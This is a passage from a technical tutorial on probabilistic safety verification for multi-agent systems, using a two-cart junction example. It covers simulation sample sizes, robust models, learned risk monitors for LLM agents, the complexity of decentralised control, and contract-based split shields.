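Raising the confidence level takes few extra runs, but ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of agents. The 10,000 repetitions that El Mqirmi and colleagues used for their flag-collecting agents are enough to estimate a capture probability to within about 0.014 at 95% confidence.

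An error of 0.001 is far too large if the permitted collision probability is one in a million. Suppose that every simulated run is free of collisions. If the true probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$, so ruling out a risk of $p$ or more requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

At 95% confidence, 299 runs without a violation rule out a risk of 1%, but ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about 3 million such runs. Estimating a one-in-a-million risk to within a tenth of its value takes about 384 million runs. The estimate $\hat p$ from $n$ runs has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p/n}$, so $1.96\sqrt{p/n}\le 0.1\,p$ requires $n\ge 384/p$.

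For a language model that takes one second per decision, 3 million runs of ten decisions each would take almost a year on one machine. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by simulating dangerous events more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If a sensor error has probability 0.01, the simulation can use 0.5 instead and multiply the weight of a run by 0.02 for every error and by 1.98 for every correct reading. This works only if the modeller knows which events lead to violations.

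Simulation cannot establish that a risk is exactly zero. A finite run without a violation also doesn't prove that the run would have stayed safe forever, unless it has reached a state from which no violation is possible.

### From the model to the real carts

Both methods give results about a model. For two carts, the calculated collision probability under turn-taking is 0, because cart 2 always knows whether cart 1 is done. Suppose instead that, at each step until cart 1 is done, cart 2 has a 0.01 probability of misreading the junction as clear and going. Cart 1 still sees correctly and stays out while cart 2 is crossing.

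In CW, cart 2 usually waits, and cart 1 remains in the junction with probability 0.2. If cart 2 misreads the junction and goes, the carts collide with probability 0.18 and remain in CW with probability 0.02:

$$x_{CW}=0.99\cdot0.2\,x_{CW}+0.01\,(0.18+0.02\,x_{CW}),\qquad x_{CW}=\frac{0.0018}{0.8018}\approx0.00225.$$

In WW, a misreading makes both carts go at once:

$$x_{WW}=0.99\,(0.9\,x_{CW}+0.1\,x_{WW})+0.01\,(0.81+0.09\,x_{CW}+0.01\,x_{WW}).$$

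WC adds nothing, because cart 1 waits there. The solution is

$$x_{WW}=\frac{0.0081+0.8919\cdot0.00225}{0.9009}\approx0.0112.$$

The policy with a certified risk of zero therefore has a collision probability of about 1.1% per crossing.

Once the model includes the error, the designer can compare remedies. If cart 2 goes only after two consecutive "clear" readings, the risk falls to about 0.003%, assuming the errors are independent. A dirty lens that causes both misreadings would remove most of this benefit.

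#### Allowing for wrong probabilities

The misreading probability of 0.01 is an estimate. An interval decision process replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper bound. A robust decision process is more general and assigns each state-action pair an ambiguity set $\Gamma(s,a)$, which contains the distributions that the modeller considers possible. If every ambiguity set contains a single distribution, the robust process is an ordinary Markov decision process.

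In their tensor trees, Wang and colleagues assume the worst permitted distribution at each step, and this distribution can differ between visits to the same state. The guarantee therefore also covers probabilities that change over time, for example because brakes wear out. The guarantee is overly cautious if the true probability is unknown but constant.

For a fixed policy $\sigma$ that is memoryless and deterministic, the highest violation probabilities satisfy

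$$x_s=\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma(s,\sigma(s))}\ \sum_{s'}\gamma(s')\,x_{s'}.$$

With intervals, the maximum is easy to find. Give every next state its lower bound, then distribute the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and respecting the upper bounds. For the state CW with an unreliable sensor, this could look as follows:

| Next state | Permitted probability | Later risk | Worst case |
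|---|---|---|---|
| collision | 0.001 to 0.003 | 1 | 0.003 |
| cart 1 still crossing alone | 0.15 to 0.25 | $x_{CW}$ | 0.25 |
| cart 1 safely out | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0 | 0.747 |

The worst case satisfies $x_{CW}=0.003+0.25\,x_{CW}$, so $x_{CW}=0.004$, compared with 0.00225 for the exact probabilities above.

Observations can supply the intervals. If a cart starts successfully in 900 of 1,000 independent attempts, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from 0.857 to 0.943 at 95% confidence. For 100 such intervals to all hold at once with 95% confidence, it is enough for each to have an error probability of at most 0.0005, which widens the margin from ±0.043 to ±0.064.

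Intervals do not account for a transition missing from the model. In the turn-taking model with a perfect sensor, the collision probability stays at 0 however wide the intervals around 0.9 and 0.8 are. The 1.1% risk appears only when the modeller adds the possibility that cart 2 goes too early.

### Models learned from recorded behaviour

Nobody can write down the transition table of a language-model agent that does household chores. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro²Guard*, estimate one from recorded runs. They describe each situation by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether a fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. Let $C_{ij}$ be the number of recorded transitions from abstract state $i$ to abstract state $j$. The estimated probability is

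$$P_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}+\alpha}{\sum_k (C_{ik}+\alpha)},$$

where the sum covers all transitions that are possible in principle. The small constant $\alpha$ prevents a possible transition from having probability 0 merely because it is absent from the recordings.

While the agent works, the system looks up the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the current one and intervenes if it is too high. In the microwave example, the risk is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is inside. Wang and Sun compare two kinds of intervention with AgentSpec, an earlier system that applies fixed rules:

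| Intervention | Runs that became unsafe | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| stop the agent at a risk of 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ask the agent to reconsider at a risk of 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent prevents most accidents, but it also prevents most of the work.

In seven driving scenarios, an estimated-risk threshold of 0.3 predicted every traffic violation or collision, 0.77 to 38.66 seconds ahead. However, for one collision scenario the paper lists the estimated risks, which exceed 0.4 in all three driving states, even when the road ahead is clear and the car is almost at a standstill. An alarm set at 0.3 would sound in all three states, so predicting that collision is weak evidence that the alarm is useful. The paper reports no false-alarm rate.

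#### What the statistical guarantee covers

The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state should differ from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$. Wang and Sun give a formula for how many observed transitions each abstract state needs. In their example with ten states, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, one state needs about 1,087 observations and has only 400, so sampling has to continue.

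Meeting this condition is not always enough, because small errors in single steps can add up over a long run. For example, suppose a fleet has a collision with probability 0.001 at each step, retires unharmed with probability 0.01 and otherwise continues. Its true probability of ever colliding is $1/11\approx0.09$. For the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the formula gives roughly 200 observations of the working fleet, which will typically include two retirements and no collision. The estimated collision probability is then 0 without the constant $\alpha$ and 0.25 with $\alpha=1$, and both differ from the true value by more than 0.05.

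The guarantee also assumes that the recorded runs are independent and come from the same mix of tasks and surroundings as later use, so it may no longer hold if the prompt or the kitchen changes.

Finally, the abstract states must contain everything that affects what happens next. If an abstraction of the two carts includes only whether the junction is empty, WW and DW become the same abstract state, although with the faulty sensor the risk is 1.1% in WW and 0 in DW. More recordings make the average of the two risks more precise but cannot separate them. Language-model agents are prone to this problem because their behaviour also depends on their prompt history.

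*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety for LLM agents. It considers runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, but finds that the guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. It rates the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low" certainty, because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. Errors can also arise before checking begins. On one benchmark, language models translated requirements into a formal planning language with the correct meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases.

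## When each agent sees only part of the state

Under the turn-taking policy for the two carts, cart 2 waits in WW and CW and goes in DW. A central controller that sees both carts can follow this rule. If cart 2 chooses for itself and sees only its own state, it cannot follow the rule, because WW, CW and DW look the same to it. The calculation on the full model is still correct, but the carts cannot carry out the resulting policy without more information.

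A local policy for agent $i$ maps the agent's own observations so far, $o^i_1\dots o^i_t$, to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Agents that choose separately follow a product of local policies:

$$\sigma(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\prod_i\sigma_i(a_i\mid o^i_1\dots o^i_t).$$

These products are a subset of the joint policies, so their violation probabilities lie between the minimum and maximum for the full model. The maximum is still a valid, conservative upper bound, but none of these products may achieve the minimum.

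### Two carts that cannot see each other

Let each cart know its own state and the number of steps so far, but nothing about the other cart. Cart 1 tries to enter the junction immediately and keeps trying until it succeeds. Cart 2 waits $k$ steps and then does the same.

After $k$ steps, cart 1 is still waiting with probability $0.1^k$. The probability that it entered at step $j$ and is still crossing at step $k$ is $0.1^{j-1}\cdot0.9\cdot0.2^{k-j}$, and the sum over all $j$ from 1 to $k$ is $9\,(0.2^k-0.1^k)$. From then on, both carts go whenever they can, and the Bellman equations have already given the collision probabilities for that case: 459/539 from WW and 9/49 from CW. The total collision probability is therefore

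$$v_k=0.1^k\cdot\frac{459}{539}+9\,(0.2^k-0.1^k)\cdot\frac{9}{49}.$$

| Steps cart 2 waits | Cart 1 still waiting | Cart 1 crossing | Collision probability | Cart 2 done after (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 85.2% | 2.36 steps |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 3.36 steps |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 5.8% | 4.36 steps |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 1.2% | 5.36 steps |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0135 | 0.26% | 6.36 steps |

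For longer waits, each additional step divides the risk by about five, and after nine steps it is below one in a million. The timetable used earlier to split the collision formula between the carts has $k=5$, and its collision probability is 0.05%, well below the 0.28% bound calculated there.

The risk is positive for every finite $k$, and no pair of blind policies can remove it unless one cart never enters. Suppose cart 1 enters at step $s$ and cart 2 enters at a later step $t$, each with positive probability. Cart 1 is still in the junction at step $t$ with probability $0.2^{t-s}$, and cart 2 cannot observe this, so a collision has positive probability. The same argument applies if cart 2 enters first or both enter together.

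This is the difference between a value that policies approach and one that some policy attains. If the only requirement is to avoid a collision, the lowest collision probability is 0, and cart 2 attains it by waiting forever. If both carts must also finish, waiting $k$ steps succeeds with probability $1-v_k$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows, but no blind policy attains 1. The limit of these waiting policies is to wait forever, which succeeds with probability 0.

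*An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Giro, 2010) proves that a single controller that sees nothing can always attain the lowest possible probability of reaching the bad states. Because it sees nothing, the controller can only play a fixed infinite sequence of actions, and some sequence attains this minimum. Giro's algorithm approximates the minimum from both sides. The lower bound is the lowest probability of a violation within $r$ steps, over all sequences of $r$ actions. The upper bound comes from trying sequences that eventually repeat a block of actions forever. The two bounds converge as $r$ grows and the algorithm tries longer sequences.

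### Why two agents are harder than one

Trying out local policies is enough for a small example, but in general their number grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with two observations and two actions has 1,023 possible observation histories over ten steps, so it has $2^{1023}\approx 9\cdot10^{307}$ deterministic local policies.

In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, the usual model for such agents, a table gives the probability of every combination of their observations. All agents share one reward. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), determined how hard it is to decide whether some joint policy reaches a required expected total reward:

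| Who decides, and what they see | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One controller that sees the state | P-complete |
| One controller that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, each with its own observations | NEXP-complete |
| The same, but the observations taken together reveal the state | NEXP-complete |

The first two rows are earlier results by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. All four results assume a fixed number of steps that is smaller than the number of states. NEXP stands for nondeterministic exponential time. Roughly, a problem is in this class if a computer can check a proposed solution, which may be exponentially long, in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms, and most complexity theorists believe that even exponential time is not enough to solve them.

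The earlier estimate for full observation gave exponential time because the input was a short description of a huge number of states. Here the input lists every state and transition, and solving the problem still takes time exponential in the length of that list.

#### The tiling proof

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman had published a simpler proof in 2000, in a conference paper with the same title. It starts from an NEXP-complete tiling problem. Given a few types of square tile and rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other, can we fill an $n$ by $n$ board that has a prescribed tile in the top left corner? The input contains $n$ as a binary number, so 21 digits are enough to describe a board with $2^{20}$ squares on each side, or about $10^{12}$ squares.

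The proof turns this puzzle into a game for two agents:

1. The environment chooses two squares at random, one bit at a time. It shows the first square only to agent 1 and the second only to agent 2.
2. Each agent names a tile for its square.
3. The environment checks the answers. If the squares are the same, the tiles must be the same. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must fit. If agent 1 has the top left corner, it must name the prescribed tile.
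4. The reward is 0 if the answers pass and −1 if they fail.

For the board above, step 1 takes 80 coin tosses. The state stores only how the two squares are related. Small automata can compute this relation as the bits arrive, so the model stays small even though the board is enormous.

A single agent that saw both squares could choose two tiles that fit together for each pair. The two agents do not know each other's square, so they can pass every check only by both following the same correct tiling of the whole board. An expected reward of 0 is possible exactly when such a tiling exists.

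The proof also implies that deciding whether local policies can guarantee a safety property with certainty is NEXP-hard, even within a fixed number of steps. If the final state records a failed check with the label "failed", an expected reward of 0 means that G ¬failed holds on every possible run. For a central controller that sees the whole state, searching the state graph is enough to decide whether such a guarantee is possible.

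In this game, neither agent can see how the two squares are related. The 2000 paper therefore needed at least three agents to handle the case in which the agents' combined observations reveal the state. It adds a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action and cannot communicate, so no agent can use what it knows.

The 2002 paper closes the gap for two agents. After naming their tiles, the agents have to repeat their squares bit by bit, and the environment uses these bits to determine how the squares are related. To discourage false answers, the environment stores one bit of each square beforehand and imposes a penalty if the repeated bit differs. Neither agent knows which of its own bits was stored.

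### What no algorithm can calculate

Without a limit on the number of steps, the worst case over local policies can be impossible to compute. *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* (Giro and D'Argenio, 2007) gives an example in which one man tosses a coin and another guesses the result without seeing it. An ordinary model checker considers all joint policies, including one that chooses "heads" for the guesser exactly when the coin shows heads. It therefore computes a maximum probability of 1 for a correct guess, whereas the maximum over local policies is 1/2.

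Giro and D'Argenio prove that no algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a given set of states over all products of local policies, or even approximate it to within a given error. The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which read a word letter by letter and move at random after each letter. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability, over all words, that such an automaton accepts. Giro and D'Argenio translate the automaton into a system whose components share too little information for the choice of letters to depend on the automaton's random moves. Choosing a policy then amounts to choosing a word, so an algorithm that approximated the highest probability for the system would also do so for the automaton.

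Trying all local policies for longer and longer runs gives lower bounds that rise towards the true value, but there is no way to tell how far below it they still are. If the states in question are violations, these bounds can show that a system is unsafe but can never certify that it is safe.

To certify safety, the designer can use an ordinary model checker to compute the highest probability of violation over all joint policies. If this value is within the bound, every local policy meets the bound too. A higher value is inconclusive, because it may come from policies that use information the agents do not have.

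The theorem concerns the highest probability of reaching a given set of states, such as the worst-case probability of a collision. Finding the lowest collision probability can be easier, as Giro's algorithm for a single blind controller shows. But if the carts must also finish, the designer needs the highest probability that both do so without a collision. This is again a highest probability of reaching a set of states, so the theorem applies.

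Giro and D'Argenio (2009) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Schedulers in Distributed Probabilistic Systems* that deterministic local policies are enough to reach the highest probability of any event, so randomising does not change the worst case. Parker notes that verification methods for a single agent with partial observation have advanced steadily, but there is much less work on games with several such agents.

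### Restrictions that make the problem easier

The tiling game is hard because each agent must remember a long history and the right response depends on what the other agent may have seen. Carts that move independently avoid this difficulty. Becker, Zilberstein, Lesser and Goldman studied such systems as "transition-independent decentralized Markov decision processes".

Suppose that each agent sees its own state, that its transitions depend only on its own state and action, and that the team's reward is a sum over steps. Fix the policy of agent 2. The probability that agent 2 is in state $s_2$ and takes action $a_2$ at step $t$ is then a fixed number $y_t(s_2,a_2)$, whatever agent 1 has done or seen. Agent 1 therefore faces an ordinary decision process of its own, with the reward

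$$\bar r_t(s_1,a_1)=\sum_{s_2,a_2}y_t(s_2,a_2)\;r(s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2).$$

In such a process, an optimal policy needs only the current state and the step number. We can replace each agent's policy with one of this form, one agent at a time, without lowering the reward. The best joint policy therefore fits in two short tables, and a computer can check a proposed pair of tables in polynomial time. This puts the problem in NP, which is provably smaller than NEXP. A blind cart has one real decision per step, whether to go if it is still waiting, so over ten steps each cart has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ deterministic policies.

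The expected number of steps that both carts spend in the junction together is a sum over steps, and it is never smaller than the collision probability. The collision probability is not such a sum, because two carts that spend three steps in the junction together collide only once. For $k=3$, the expected number of steps is 0.0129 and the collision probability is 0.0124. The expected number is zero exactly when the collision probability is zero.

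Communication can also help agents that each see only part of the state. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1982 algorithm by Hsu and Marcus for agents that share their information at every step with a one-step delay. The delay matters little for the carts, because a cart that was done one step ago is still done. If cart 2 goes as soon as it hears that cart 1 is done, the carts never collide and need 5.72 steps on average. If cart 2 gets no information about cart 1 and waits four steps instead, the carts take longer and still have a 0.26% risk of collision.

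Planning takes far more computation when delays are longer. When agents share their information only every $K$ steps, an algorithm by Ooi and colleagues needs a state space that grows doubly exponentially with $K$.

### Splitting a shield between agents

A central shield lists the safe joint actions in each state. If the agents choose separately, each agent $i$ needs its own list of permitted actions, called a mask $R^i$, and every combination of permitted actions must be safe. The permitted joint actions then form the Cartesian product $R^1\times\dots\times R^n$. The full set of safe joint actions may not have this form, in which case the masks exclude some safe joint actions.

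Adalat and colleagues show this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only (1,1) is unsafe. With 0 as "wait" and 1 as "go", this is the state WW. Suppose the team reward is highest for (1,0). If each agent's mask must be safe whatever the other agent does, the masks allow only (0,0). This is the same deadlock as for the carts earlier, and it rules out (1,0), the best safe joint action.

The safe set contains two larger rectangles. One lets agent 1 choose freely and holds agent 2 at 0, and the other does the reverse. No rectangle contains both (1,0) and (0,1) without also containing the unsafe (1,1), so a split shield has to forbid either (1,0) or (0,1). Researchers have proposed several ways to make this choice.

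Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) start from a central shield. According to Adalat and colleagues, their method begins with one safe joint action and adds actions to the agents' masks one at a time, as long as every combination stays safe and the agents can still identify the shield's next state locally. The agents don't need to communicate. In the example, starting from (0,0), the method keeps (1,0) if it enlarges agent 1's mask first, but excludes (1,0) if it enlarges agent 2's mask first. The procedure as described has no step that favors the rectangle with the higher reward.

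Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) put the agents in a fixed order and let each agent assume only what earlier agents guarantee. For the carts, cart 2 can come first and guarantee that it will stay out until cart 1 is done, so cart 1, which comes second, can go safely. The agents also learn in this order, so each trains with partners that already behave as they will later. The method does not work if the guarantees depend on each other in a circle, as when two robots carry a pane of glass and each can keep its end level only while the other does.

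#### Certifying all promises at once

Adalat and colleagues allow such circles. They call a set of promises, one safety formula per agent, a contract. For the carts, a contract could be:

- cart 1: G (¬done₁ ∨ ¬cross₁), "I do not cross again once I am done";
- cart 2: G (¬cross₂ ∨ done₁), "I cross only when cart 1 is done".

Together, these formulas imply that the carts are never both in the junction. The method then checks whether the agents can keep the promises:

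1. Compile each promise into a monitor and combine all the monitors with the joint states.
2. Delete every state in which some monitor is bad.
3. Delete every state without a rectangle of actions whose possible successors all remain.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes. The contract is certified if the initial state survives.

Step 3 looks for whole rectangles, whereas the search for a central shield looks for single joint actions. For the carts, step 2 deletes WC and CC. Under the largest remaining rectangle in WW, cart 1 may wait or go and cart 2 must wait. In DW, cart 2 may also go. All seven remaining states have a suitable rectangle, so the contract is certified.

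Circular promises, in which each agent promises to behave only as long as the other does, can fail because both agents can break them in the same step. The check rules this out by verifying that all promises hold at the start and that every combination of permitted actions leads to another state in which they all hold, so by induction they hold forever.

The cart contract rules out the joint action in which cart 2 goes first, but a second contract with the roles reversed allows it. Adalat and colleagues build a library of certified contracts and let the agents try them during training. The agents use one contract for a block of five or ten episodes and record the team's reward. A selection rule then favours contracts with high recent rewards and, in most environments, those with few recent trials. The agents switch contracts only between episodes, so every episode is safe. They can learn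 an optimal safe policy only if a contract in the library permits it, and there is no proof that the selection rule settles on the right contract.

Adalat and colleagues separately require that each agent be able to work out its own mask from the current contract and its own observations. Cart 2's mask differs between CW and DW, so cart 2 has to know whether cart 1 is done. A cart that cannot see the other fails this condition for the contract above, and needs either a message or a mask that always makes it wait. The method also rules out a policy such as waiting nine steps and accepting a risk below one in a million, because a contract must hold on every run. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic promises for future work.

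### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested 15 learning methods, including two that use contracts, in six simulated environments. They trained each method three times per environment, for a million steps each time. The table shows the number of candidate contracts and whether the safety formula has an ordinary split shield, which is one whose masks are safe whatever the other agents do.

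| Environment | What must never happen | Ordinary split shield | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | a car follows too closely or falls too far behind | yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland | trains on a single track block each other | yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | an agent tries to lift food that is too heavy for the agents present | yes | 4,097 | 390 |
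| Connector | an agent blocks another's reserved route | no | 4,097 | 81 |
| Pressure Plate | a runner is cut off behind a closed door | no | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE | an empty warehouse robot blocks a loaded one | no | 1,369 | 16 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. Without promises, the runner's mask has to account for the possibility that a holder walks away, so the comparison shield keeps the runner out of the doorways. Under a contract, the holders promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner may pass.

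Where an ordinary split shield exists, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with that shield. Their learning curves approached that of a shielded central controller, which chooses all agents' actions together. Training took no longer than with ordinary shields. One of the two contract methods took 0.73 to 1.04 hours per run. These training times exclude the time needed to build the library.

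The experiments support the claim that promises recover useful joint behaviour, but they do not show that circular promises are needed. None of the 15 methods uses ordered promises as Brorholt and colleagues do. In Pressure Plate, ordered promises would be enough, since the holders can keep theirs without the runner's help. The selection rule also had few contracts to choose between. Only one or two certified contracts per environment required more than the safety formula itself, except in RWARE, which had none. Pressure Plate had only one certified contract.

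All six environments have two or three controlled agents, so the results provide little evidence about large fleets. The check works on joint states combined with one monitor per agent, and the number of these combinations still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Parker wrote in 2023 that progress with assume-guarantee methods in probabilistic model checking remained limited.

Every certificate also depends on a finite abstraction of the environment. The abstraction must preserve the truth of every label in the formulas and every transition that matters to the monitors. It does not need the exact probabilities, but a missing transition can invalidate the guarantee. For example, if cart 2 sometimes misreads the junction as clear and the abstraction omits this, the contract is still certified, but its masks rely on a false observation and the carts can collide.
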